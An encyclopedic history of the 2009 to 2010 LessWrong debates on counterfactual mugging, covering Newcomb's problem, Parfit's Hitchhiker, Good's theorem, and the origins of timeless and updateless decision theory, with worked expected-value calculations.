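# Counterfactual mugging and the LessWrong debates on updateless decision theory, 2009 to 2010

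## Before March 2009: prediction problems, precommitment and updating

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. Vladimir Nesov posted it in March 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality. A near-perfect predictor asks you for $100 because you have lost a coin toss. The debate over whether to pay grew into one over whether a rational agent should act on what it has observed. That debate led to Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and a published outline of Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

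The people who debated counterfactual mugging could already draw on older puzzles. In each, someone predicts what an agent will do and acts on the prediction, and an agent that reasons in the ordinary way ends up worse off than one that does not.

### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the oldest of these puzzles to test his own ideas, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces an open box A, which holds $1,000, and a closed box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has studied the agent, put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B, and left. LessWrong writers usually call the predictor Omega, and they stipulate that it is honest.

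Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the highest expected value conditional on the agent's doing it. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Taking only box B ("one-boxing") is then strong evidence that the box is full, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both boxes ("two-boxing") is strong evidence that box B is empty, and its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. With these prizes, EDT favors one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

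Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. The agent's choice cannot affect what is in box B, because the predictor filled it or left it empty yesterday. Let *q* be the agent's probability that box B is full. One-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes. The predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent nearly always gets only $1,000.

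Nozick remarked that almost everyone finds the right answer to Newcomb's problem obvious, but that people split about evenly over which answer it is. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), co-written by Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, says that Newcomb himself would have taken only box B. Yudkowsky judged in a January 2008 blog post, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that two-boxing was the dominant view among decision theorists.

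Two-boxers also argued that EDT goes wrong in a similar problem. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing to prevent cancer. Two-boxers think one-boxing is the same mistake, even though it pays more.

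One-boxers often ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, answers through a character called Rachel in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel says that the predictor knew her type, so the million was never on offer to her and $1,000 was the most she could get. She admits wishing she were the other type, because she would like that type's options, but she doesn't concede that she chose badly among her own.

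Yudkowsky did not accept the answer, because Omega rewards the predicted choice, however the agent reaches it, and Rachel could have made that choice. If Omega instead paid people for having a certain gene, or for always picking the option that comes last in the alphabet, losing would not count against the loser's reasoning. The game seems to me too easy to win to be called rigged, but Rachel's main point still stands, since the contents of the box are already fixed when she reasons about it. She judges an act given those contents, while Yudkowsky judges a way of choosing by how much money it earns.

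### Precommitment and Parfit's Hitchhiker

Precommitment means binding yourself to a later choice before you learn the facts that would tempt you out of it. Both camps agree that a CDT agent should bind itself to one-box if it can do so *before* the predictor studies it, because the binding causes the predictor to fill box B. At 99% accuracy, the binding raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000, so the agent should pay up to $979,000 for it. Once the predictor has gone, the same agent would pay up to $1,000 to get out of it. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a CDT agent would turn down an offer to bind itself not to smoke in the smoking case, since the vow wouldn't change whether it has the lesion. This is some evidence that the two problems are less alike than the two-boxers suppose.

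Derek Parfit's case of the stranded driver needs no superhuman predictor. Parfit (1984) tells the original in the first person in *Reasons and Persons*. His car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises a great reward for a ride home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He also knows that he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. LessWrong readers know the case as Parfit's Hitchhiker, in a harsher version that Yudkowsky set out in a July 2009 post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can’t Solve*. In that version, the hitchhiker is dying of thirst, the price is $100 from a cash machine in town, and the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist famous for reading faces.

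Once the hitchhiker is in town, he has already been rescued and would gain nothing by paying the $100, so an agent that chooses afresh at that point keeps the money. The hitchhiker can work this out in the desert, so when he says he will pay, he knows that it is false. The driver sees this in his face and leaves without him.

Parfit argues that the hitchhiker cannot simply decide, in the desert, to keep his promise. A person who knows that he never acts against his own interest also knows that he would break the promise, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

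EDT does well on Newcomb's problem but fails here. The LessWrong explainer *Parfit's Hitchhiker* points out that an EDT agent in town already knows it has been rescued, so paying would give it no further evidence of rescue. It would refuse to pay, and so it too dies in the desert. Hitchhikers who would pay can do better even if the driver sometimes misjudges them. Suppose the hitchhiker values survival at $1,000,000 and the driver judges correctly only 60% of the time. A hitchhiker who would pay has an expected value of 0.6 × $999,900 = $599,940, compared with 0.4 × $1,000,000 = $400,000 for one who would not.

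A decision method has *reflective consistency* if an agent using it would not want to replace it with another. CDT lacks this property in both problems, and EDT lacks it in the desert problem. Parfit held that the desert case does not refute the theory of self-interest. Under that theory, the stranded man should become trustworthy if he can, though the act of paying is still irrational. Parfit saw no contradiction in this, because a theory can recommend acquiring a disposition without endorsing every act that results from it. Yudkowsky took this mismatch between disposition and act as a reason to look for another theory.

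Yudkowsky's reason had a lot to do with his work at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the safety of future AI. He expected such an AI to be able to rewrite its own code, which would make precommitment easy. His 2010 paper *Timeless Decision Theory* works through the case of an AI that follows CDT and expects to meet a Newcomb problem. Rewriting itself as a one-boxer before the predictor looks would cause box B to be full, so CDT itself recommends the rewrite. Anyone who builds an AI on CDT therefore cannot count on it to keep following CDT, and would want to know what it turns into. The AI might also foresee only that some such problem will come up, without knowing which. It would then need a general method that does well whenever others act on predictions of its choices, not just a rule for Newcomb's boxes. In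 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out such a method but that writing it up would take a small book.

### Updating, and why information should never hurt

If the hitchhiker makes a mistake in town, it is to take account of where he is. Few would dispute that a rational agent should take account of what it has learned, and the standard way to do this is to update. To *update* is to replace your earlier probabilities, called your *prior*, with probabilities conditional on what you have observed, and then to choose by the new ones. The new probability of a hypothesis is the prior probability of the hypothesis and the observation together, divided by the prior probability of the observation.

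Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a bet on a racehorse, Red Rum, that wins or loses you $1. To add some numbers, suppose you think the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing to you. A tipster offers a free forecast. You think there is a 40% chance that he forecasts a win and the horse wins, and a 10% chance that he forecasts a win and the horse loses. If he forecasts a win, your probability that the horse wins becomes 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, and the bet is now worth 60 cents. Assuming he is just as reliable when he forecasts a loss, you don't bet in that case, and you lose nothing. Each forecast has an even chance, so choosing after you hear the tip is worth 30 cents to you, while choosing without it is worth nothing.

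The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is no accident. In the standard theory, a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses. (Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to Hosiasson in 1931 and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.) Write E₁, E₂ and so on for the possible findings, and EU(A | E) for the expected utility of act A given finding E. Then:

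- choosing now is worth max over A of Σ P(Eₖ) · EU(A | Eₖ)
- looking first is worth Σ P(Eₖ) · max over A of EU(A | Eₖ)

In the first line the agent must pick a single act for every finding, while in the second it picks the best act for each finding separately. Since it can still pick the same act every time, the second sum cannot be smaller. Ahmed and Salow compare a government that may set a different tax regime in each state with one that must impose a single regime on the whole country. If nothing else changes, the first government can always do at least as well.

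The proof treats P(Eₖ) and the payoffs as the same in both lines, so it assumes that neither looking nor being the kind of agent that looks affects them. A predictor can make that assumption false. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a choice between a black box and a white box. Before choosing, you may glance out of the window to check for rain. If the predictor expected you to glance, it put $1 in the black box and left the white one empty. If it expected you not to, it put $2 in the white box and left the black one empty. You think either prediction equally likely. If you don't glance, you take the white box, which has an expected value of $1. If you glance, you become confident that the predictor foresaw it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by your earlier probabilities. The weather has no bearing on the money. Free information is safe only when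 nobody's behaviour depends on predicting whether you will look or how you will respond to what you see.

Schwarz also applies the point to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent may look into box B before choosing and the predictor has taken this into account. An EDT agent should refuse to look. After looking, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, because box A would add $1,000 either way, and a predictor that foresees this leaves box B empty.

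### Drescher's transparent boxes

The computer scientist Gary Drescher described a variant of Newcomb's problem in his book *Good and Real* (2006) in which box B is also transparent, so the agent cannot avoid seeing what is in it before choosing.

If the predictor filled box B whenever it predicted that the agent would one-box, an agent could make every prediction wrong by taking both boxes on seeing box B full and only box B on seeing it empty. Drescher's predictor therefore predicts what the agent *would* do on seeing the million. Yudkowsky's July 2009 post describes a stricter rule, under which Omega fills box B only if it predicts that the agent will one-box whether the box looks full or empty. The post also gives Omega a 1% error rate. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make, and the table shows the average winnings of three policies at the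 1% error rate.

| Policy | Omega asks only about a full box | Omega asks about a full box and an empty one |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B, whatever it holds | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Take only box B if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT agents both end up in the bottom row. The CDT agent reasons as before. The EDT agent would have earned $990,000 on average with the lid closed, but once it can see the million, leaving box A behind no longer gives it evidence that the million is there, so it takes both boxes. Because the predictor anticipates this, the agent almost never sees a million. Seeing inside the box lowers its winnings by $979,000 on average, and it would pay to have the box made opaque.

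Drescher's answer was to take only the full box. As Clark summarized the argument in his 2006 review of *Good and Real*, an act can be a means to an end without causing it, through what Drescher calls a subjunctive link, so it can be rational to act for the sake of something you already know to be the case. Clark, a sympathetic reader, admitted that the idea had not become intuitive to him on a first reading.

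Someone who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box still gets a million, just as the hitchhiker who pays survives. Under the stricter rule, an agent with the winning policy must also leave the $1,000 when box B is empty. This happens one time in a hundred, when Omega makes a mistake, and the agent then goes home with nothing.

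## March to July 2009: Nesov's thought experiment and the argument over paying

Drescher's agent seldom faces an empty box, but Nesov devised a problem in which the agent has to choose only after losing a coin toss.

### The problem

In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have worked out whether you would pay the $100 on tails, and given you $10,000 if you would. Nothing else in the world depends on whether you pay.

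Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth

-$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950

and being someone who refuses is worth $0, since no money changes hands either way. But the coin has landed, and you will never see the $10,000.

Nesov specifies that you first hear of the game after the toss, so you couldn't have committed yourself beforehand by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you refused Omega. His postscript removes two other reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so paying can't earn you anything in a later round. Nesov also addresses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all the branches, so you can't justify paying on the grounds that another version of you is collecting the $10,000. One reader objected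 that such a coin isn't fair. Others replied that the 0.5 probability describes what you knew before the toss, and that a distant digit of pi would work as well as a coin.

Nesov ended by asking whether giving up the $100 counts as winning. He was testing a slogan from *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, that rational agents should win. One-boxers and hitchhikers who pay win, but someone who pays Omega on tails just loses $100. Nesov told a reader he had designed the puzzle so that the correct decision, as he understood it, would look like losing. LessWrong's wiki calls this a "mixed-upside" case, because the benefit of paying goes to a possible version of you that saw the coin land heads.

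A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had described a nearly identical case in 2007, crediting it to Josh von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar, to whom he may give a penny, or a god. The god gives him a gold coin if and only if he would have given a penny to a beggar that day. Von Korff's rule was to plan all your future decisions to maximize your expected utility as it stands now, and then stick to the plan, which means giving the penny. He added that if this were the only way to get food, people would notice that the generous were doing well, and generosity would spread. His traveller goes out every day, so a generous one can expect to gain overall before long, whereas the encounter in Nesov's version happens only once.

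### The case for paying

Almost everyone agrees that you should bind yourself to pay if you get the chance before the toss. As LessWrong's wiki notes, the dispute is only over what to do if you haven't bound yourself. MBlume, a LessWrong member, thought this should make no difference. He asked readers to imagine Omega turning up to apologize that it would have given them $10,000 if it hadn't predicted that they would refuse to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. MBlume argued that if you want to be that sort of person, you had better pay when the coin lands tails.

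Wishing you had been willing to pay is not enough to justify paying. Another reader swapped the amounts, so that Omega apologizes for withholding $100 because you would not have paid $10,000 on tails. You would still wish you had been willing, although you would be right to turn that bet down in advance. MBlume's argument therefore depends on the original bet's expected gain of $4,950, and on the claim that you should still act on a calculation made before the toss once the coin has landed.

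He tried to state that claim as a rule that you should take any action your past self would have committed you to, given perfect knowledge and your current preferences. He soon saw that a past self with perfect knowledge would have known the coin would land tails, and would not have committed. He then proposed that, for a rational agent, "What would you do in situation X?" and "What would you want to precommit to doing in situation X?" are the same question. A critic answered that these are still two situations, because the person who wants to precommit knows about the toss but not the result, while the person Omega asks for money knows both.

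One commenter offered a more everyday version. A sweepstake sells tickets at $100 each for a prize of $10,000. Only two tickets are left when the sellers reach your house, and you are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. The ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it, and some readers would happily repay him. Unlike in Nesov's thought experiment, though, you will see Bob again and may want him to do the same another time, and nothing in the story makes your prize depend on whether you would have repaid him for a losing ticket.

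Yudkowsky, arguing from his work on AI, wrote in the thread that any agent that refuses in situations like this will modify itself into one that pays. He had little interest in decision theories that are unstable in this way. If an agent expects to face Omega's game one day with probability *r*, rewriting itself now is worth *r* × $4,950. An April 2010 LessWrong post put the same argument in its title, *Self-modification is the correct justification for updateless decision theory*. LessWrong's *Updateless decision theory* applies the argument to EDT as well as CDT, since agents of both kinds refuse Omega when it asks but would see the value of agreeing beforehand.

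### The case for refusing

A refuser can accept all of this about the time before the toss. One commenter wrote, "Precommitting is something that you can only do before the coin is flipped," and added that Omega rewards a precommitment but is asking for a commitment. You now know how the coin landed, which your earlier self did not, and rational agents are supposed to use what they learn. Another refuser compared the request to an offer of a losing lottery ticket after the draw. You shouldn't buy it, even at cost price, although you should have bought one before the draw if tickets were worth more than they cost.

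A defender of paying objected that the lottery comparison leaves out the predictor. The objection is fair, since no lottery pays its winners according to what they would have done with a losing ticket. But Omega's prediction affects the payout only if the coin lands heads, and the refuser knows that it landed tails.

Yudkowsky's self-modification argument shows what kind of agent to become before the toss, but it doesn't help much if an agent first considers the matter when Omega is already asking for the $100. Turning itself into an agent that always pays would then cost it $100 and gain it $4,950 for each further game it expects. One commenter did this calculation and concluded that he should pay only if the chance of another game was above 2%. Nesov's postscript sets that chance at zero, so the agent should, by its own standards, keep the money.

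This may be enough for people who design AI systems, since they do their work before any coin toss. One of the most persistent refusers in the thread agreed that programmers should write an AI that pays Omega, but still held that someone who first faces the choice after the coin lands tails should refuse. Parfit took the same position on the desert case, but that position doesn't help someone who wants a theory that an agent would be content to keep.

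Another objection to paying is that an agent may not care about worlds that did not happen. One comment in the 2009 thread acknowledged that an agent whose preferences and prior cover only tails worlds has no reason to pay, and LessWrong writers returned to the objection years later. A less unusual agent might care about every outcome it still considers possible. It would gladly commit to paying before the toss but would stop caring about heads once it saw tails. Those values look consistent, and it is hard to say what mistake the agent is making.

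The best reply is a variant called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. According to LessWrong's wiki, Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it came up with it independently. Omega asks you for $100 however the coin lands, then pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and someone who never pays gets nothing. Ignoring the outcome that didn't happen therefore costs you money in the actual world.

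This is a strong argument against ignoring unrealized possibilities as a general policy, but a weaker one about Nesov's problem, where the payer really is worse off on tails. A payer who had also bet $5,050 on tails at even odds would finish $4,950 ahead whichever way the coin landed. But they would have to place that bet before the toss, when they haven't yet heard of the game.

### No-mega

A LessWrong user called Caspian attacked the $4,950 itself. Suppose there is a second predictor, No-mega, as honest and accurate as Omega. No-mega explains counterfactual mugging to you and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused Omega, or nothing if you would have paid. You have no choice to make. Now suppose you are about to open a magic box, from which No-mega will emerge with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − *p*. Someone who would pay Omega can expect 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars, and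 someone who would refuse can expect 10,000*p*. Paying is the better policy only when

4,950(1 − *p*) > 10,000*p*

which means that *p* must be below about 0.33. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475.

The usual reply is that the problem stipulates that you meet Omega. Nesov said he was recommending only a decision to pay in exactly the situation he had described, not a promise to give $100 to anyone who asks. By the time you have to choose, you have already met Omega, while No-mega is only a possibility.

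One reader noticed that this reply creates a problem for anyone who pays. The payer dismisses No-mega because Omega is the one who turned up, a fact learned by observation. The payer then needs a reason to take account of seeing Omega but not of hearing that the coin landed tails.

A better answer is to include every possible predictor in the calculation from the start. For any No-mega that rewards refusers, you can imagine another predictor that rewards people who would have paid. If you have no reason to think either more likely, they cancel out, and you can decide based on Omega's offer alone. The case for paying depends on which predictors you thought likely before you met one, so anyone who had good reason to expect No-mega should refuse.

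Con artists are a more realistic worry than No-mega. A commenter calculated that you should commit to paying if there is even a 1% chance that Omega's claims are true, given an expected prize of $5,000 and an expected cost of $50, but noticed that an impostor can always promise a bigger prize. Nesov's problem avoids this by making Omega's honesty certain, so a policy of paying the real Omega doesn't require you to pay a stranger who says the same things.

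### The simulation argument

Some readers thought that you should pay because you might be a simulation. When the coin lands heads, Omega has to find out what you would do on tails. If it does this by simulating you and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails, you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the original. If you are the simulation, the real coin landed heads, and paying earns the real you $10,000. If you are the original, paying costs $100. If each possibility has a probability of one half and the simulation's $100 doesn't count as a loss, the expected value of paying is again $4,950. Even a CDT agent could accept this reasoning if it cared about the real person's money, because the simulation's choice causes Omega to hand over the prize.

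Nesov replied that predicting a choice need not involve simulating the person who makes it. Omega might only have to check which decision theory you follow. In that case, you could not be Omega's simulation, and the argument gives you no reason to pay.

The argument also goes wrong when Omega does run copies. In a counterexample from a later LessWrong discussion, Omega asks for $101 on tails and pays $100 on heads if it predicts that you would have paid. On heads, it runs two simulations of you, and both hear "tails". Over many games, two-thirds of those who hear "tails" are simulations, so you should assign a probability of 2/3 to being one. Paying then seems worthwhile, since 2/3 × $100 is more than 1/3 × $101. Yet anyone who follows this reasoning loses 50 cents a game on average, because they lose $101 on half the tosses and gain $100 on the other half.

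The mistake is to count the same $100 twice. The two copies make the same choice, and Omega pays once for it, so neither copy can take credit for the whole prize. If you count the prize once, you compare 0.5 × $100 with 0.5 × $101. You would have made the same calculation before the toss without any simulations, so the copies add nothing to the argument.

### Where the 0.5 comes from

MBlume would pay, but he was not sure he could justify the numbers. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, posted in July 2009, he asked which information the calculation should use. When Omega asks for the money, your probability of heads is zero, so the expected value of paying is -$100. The 0.5 is the probability you would have given to heads if you had heard about the toss but not the result.

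With a fair coin, that earlier probability is easy to find. MBlume replaced the coin with an urn that holds either a red marble or a blue one. If the marble is blue, Omega asks you for 1,000 units of utility. If it is red, Omega gives you 1,000 units, provided you would have paid on blue. Because the stakes are equal, paying is the better policy exactly when the probability of red is above one half. You have spent years investigating the marble, and your estimate of that probability has gone up and down. Without your knowledge, other people have run a prediction market on the marble's color, and Omega now shows you a chart of the prices.

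Suppose you thought red was 70% likely ten years ago and 40% likely yesterday. By the older estimate, paying is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,000 = 400 units. By yesterday's estimate, it is worth 0.4 × 1,000 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −200 units. So if you follow the rule "do what your earlier self would have wanted", you pay if you use the older estimate and refuse if you use yesterday's.

One reader gave the standard advice to use all the information you have, which means refusing to pay once Omega has told you that the marble is blue. Another replied that the probability you need is conditional on the game taking place, not on your being the one who has to pay. On this view, what you learn by looking into the urn after Omega has reported the color doesn't count. The same commenter admitted that it is tricky to say which of your other information does, and compared the question to hindsight bias in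 the law. A court judging whether someone was careless has to work out how likely the accident looked beforehand, even though it knows the accident happened.

The prediction market is harder still, because the evidence existed before the game but you hadn't seen it. A critic in the thread observed that MBlume had no general method for these problems. MBlume had tried both decisions on Nesov's problem and kept the one that was reflectively consistent. Yudkowsky had conceded the day before that he could explain informally why one should pay but had no general algorithm that produced that answer.

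### Meacham on binding

Philosophers were discussing a related question at the time. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) asked whether a decision theory can be excused for bad results that its followers would have avoided if they could bind themselves. One of his examples comes from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on forever, and offers Eve all the pieces, one after another, within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, a loss of 10 units. Accepting any given piece leaves her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

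Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne concluded that Eve's problem is her inability to bind herself, not the theory she follows. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a theory has counterintuitive results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results don't count against it. Meacham doesn't discuss Nesov's problem, but someone who refuses to pay could use the principle to defend CDT there, since a CDT agent offered a contract to pay before the toss would have signed it.

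Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind itself has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but she would then be in a different situation. He grants that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding, but some theories keep Eve in Eden without binding.

This removes the refuser's excuse, but it also weakens the simplest argument for paying. If the version with a binding contract is a different problem, then the fact that you would have signed one doesn't settle whether you should pay without it. Schwarz similarly argues that committing yourself to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem effectively turns your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan instead of making a decision.

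A defender of paying can answer with a theory that Meacham himself constructs, which he calls committal decision theory. It ranks complete strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(wᵢ : S) · iu(wᵢ)

where the sum runs over the possible worlds wᵢ. The term ic(wᵢ : S) is the agent's initial probability for a world, on the supposition that it follows S, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility it initially gave to that world. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for its present situation. It needs no contract, willpower or earlier promise. If it initially gave heads a probability of 0.5, the evidential version of the theory tells it to pay Omega, because strategies that include paying are worth $4,950 more.

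The causal version depends on when Omega makes its prediction. Meacham considers a Newcomb predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent that can bind itself still takes both boxes, because the binding comes too late to influence her. Likewise, if Omega had made its prediction before the agent existed, a CDT agent would have no reason to rewrite itself to pay. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to say that *any* agent would do so. A CDT agent would rewrite itself only if that could still affect the prediction.

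Meacham also considers why anyone should act on their initial probabilities when they have better ones, a question refusers kept asking. He replies that the question is hard to ask without assuming the answer. If "reasonable" means maximizing expected utility by your current probabilities, the critic has assumed the standard theory. If it means following committal decision theory, the agent is already being reasonable. He leaves open whether the initial probabilities are the first ones the agent ever had or the ones it should have had with no evidence, which could decide whether to pay in MBlume's urn.

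A refuser can make the same reply, since the payer has assumed a theory too. Meacham judges a theory by whether its advice is intuitively correct, and he admits that his own has some odd results. It would advise an alcoholic to go to a bar on the basis of a plan not to drink, even though she expects to break it. Intuition supports his theory in Eve's case, since hardly anyone thinks that she should eat the whole apple, but it gives much less support in counterfactual mugging, where Nesov's readers disagreed about whether paying was the right answer.

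## July 2009 to 2010: timeless and updateless decision theory

In his July 2009 post on problems he couldn't solve, Yudkowsky called paying Omega the only reflectively consistent answer. But his unpublished timeless decision theory (TDT) did not recommend it. He still lacked a rule for deciding as if you didn't know how the coin had landed, and then acting on that decision even though you do know.

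He did know roughly where TDT stopped working. It could handle Newcomb's predictor or the driver in the desert, whose behavior depends only on what you choose in the situation you actually face. It failed on counterfactual mugging because what Omega does on heads depends on what you would do on tails.

Readers found it hard to help Yudkowsky with a theory they hadn't seen. One compared it to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, gave up waiting and posted his own theory on 13 August. Yudkowsky published a summary of TDT six days later.

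### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, relies on causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. Suppose someone sends copies of one letter to Mars and Venus. If you haven't read the letter, you can learn what is in the Venus envelope by opening the Mars one. If you read it before it was copied, you learn nothing new about one envelope by opening the other. In general, when neither of two things affects the other and you know all their common causes, learning about one should give you no more information about the other.

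Now suppose you send two calculators instead, one to Mars and one to Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. You have inspected every part of both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication. When the Mars calculator shows 56,088, you learn what the Venus one shows, even though you already knew all their physical common causes. Yudkowsky concluded that the graph needs another node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with arrows to both displays. Your uncertainty about that node is *logical uncertainty*, which means the answer is mathematically determined but you haven't worked it out.

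In his 2010 manuscript on TDT, Yudkowsky uses bets to show what goes wrong without the extra node. Suppose you know that 678 × 987 is either 669,186 or 669,168 and think the two equally likely. If the displays of two distant calculators were independent, the first would have a 25% chance of showing 669,186 while the second showed 669,168. A ticket paying $100 in that event would be worth $25, but no sensible person would buy it for even ten cents.

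An agent's decision is also the result of a computation, so TDT gives it a node of the same kind. If Omega predicts the agent by running or analyzing the same computation, an arrow leads from that node to Omega's prediction as well as to the agent's act. The agent chooses as though it set the value of the node. In symbols, it picks the action A that maximizes

Σ U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

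where the sum runs over the possible outcomes O, and U(O) is the utility of each. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, then that would be so". To work out the probability, the agent cuts the arrows leading into the decision node, sets the node to A, and follows the arrows leading out. CDT performs the same surgery on the physical act, which leaves Omega's earlier prediction as it was.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the node to "one-box" makes it 99% likely that Omega filled box B, so one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion is upstream of the decision. Cutting the arrows leaves the lesion's probability unchanged, so smoking gains the agent $1,000. TDT therefore recommends one-boxing, but it agrees with two-boxers that the agent should smoke.

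One critic asked whether TDT simply assumes the answer to Newcomb's problem by stipulating that changing one instance of the computation changes the others. Yudkowsky returned to the calculator example in his reply, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. He argued that if you have inspected your own code and Omega's, and neither act causes the other, only the unknown result of the shared computation can explain why the acts match.

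This is a good argument for putting the node in the graph, but a two-boxer could accept the graph and still make the cut at the physical act. Yudkowsky concedes in the manuscript that using his diagrams doesn't commit anyone to his decision rule. He argues separately against cutting at the act. Suppose a CDT agent thinks there is a 63% chance that box B is full, because that is how often the predictor has filled it in the past. Someone offers the agent a third option, to take both boxes and also stake $100 on a bet that returns $500 if box B is full. By the agent's figures the bet is worth 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215, so it accepts. It almost certainly loses, because the predictor foresaw the choice and left box B empty. A CDT agent that knew its own habits would expect an empty box and refuse the bet, but it would still take both boxes, so the argument works only against two-boxers that don't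 take their own habits into account.

An agent using TDT also pays in Parfit's Hitchhiker. The hitchhiker in town knows that the driver rescued him, but the rescue depended on his decision whether to pay, and TDT recalculates everything that depends on the decision, including facts the agent has already observed. He reasons that if he had decided not to pay, the driver would have left him in the desert.

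The agent's decision doesn't affect Omega's coin, so once a TDT agent has conditioned on tails, it holds the coin at tails while it compares its options. Paying then costs $100 and gains the agent nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have committed to paying, so TDT fails Yudkowsky's own test of reflective consistency.

A reader of *Ingredients* found a different failure, using the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player 0. Omega enters two identical AIs that run TDT, and you submit a third AI, whose code they can read. The TDT agents don't know which opponent they face in a given match. If you submit a CDT agent, it will always defect. A TDT agent will still cooperate, because it expects 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from cooperating, since its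 twin will do the same, and only 1 from defecting. Your CDT agent therefore gets 6, while a TDT agent in its place would have got 5, so even someone who follows TDT should submit CDT. Yudkowsky answered that he had claimed reflective consistency only for problems where the payoff depends on your decision and not on the algorithm that produces it, but he agreed that the case was interesting.

The 2010 manuscript is more than a hundred pages long, but Yudkowsky put off stating the algorithm formally because he wanted to add more steps to it.

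### Dai's updateless theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai asks you to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your source code S and an input X containing all your memories and sensory data, and you must return an output Y. Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. If S returns Y on input X, every program that calls S with X receives Y. So does any program that uses a different subroutine that always gives the same answers as S, and Omega's prediction could be such a subroutine.

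The AI doesn't know which program its universe is, so its designers give it a list of *world programs* and preferences about how each of them runs. In the simplest case, these preferences consist of a probability for each program and a utility for each way it might run. LessWrong writers came to call the theory updateless decision theory (UDT), and this first version is UDT1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restated its rule formally. On input X, the algorithm returns the output Y that maximizes

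EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

Each E is a list of complete histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is its utility. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would produce the histories in E if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

Dai called M a "mathematical intuition" and assumed it without building it. He regarded reasoning under logical uncertainty as an open problem. TDT had much the same gap, since Yudkowsky had no general method for finding which computations belong in a graph and how they connect.

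UDT1 never sets a world's probability to zero because of something the AI has seen. The AI can ignore any world programs that never call S with input X and don't otherwise depend on S's output for X, because they add the same amount to the value of every option.

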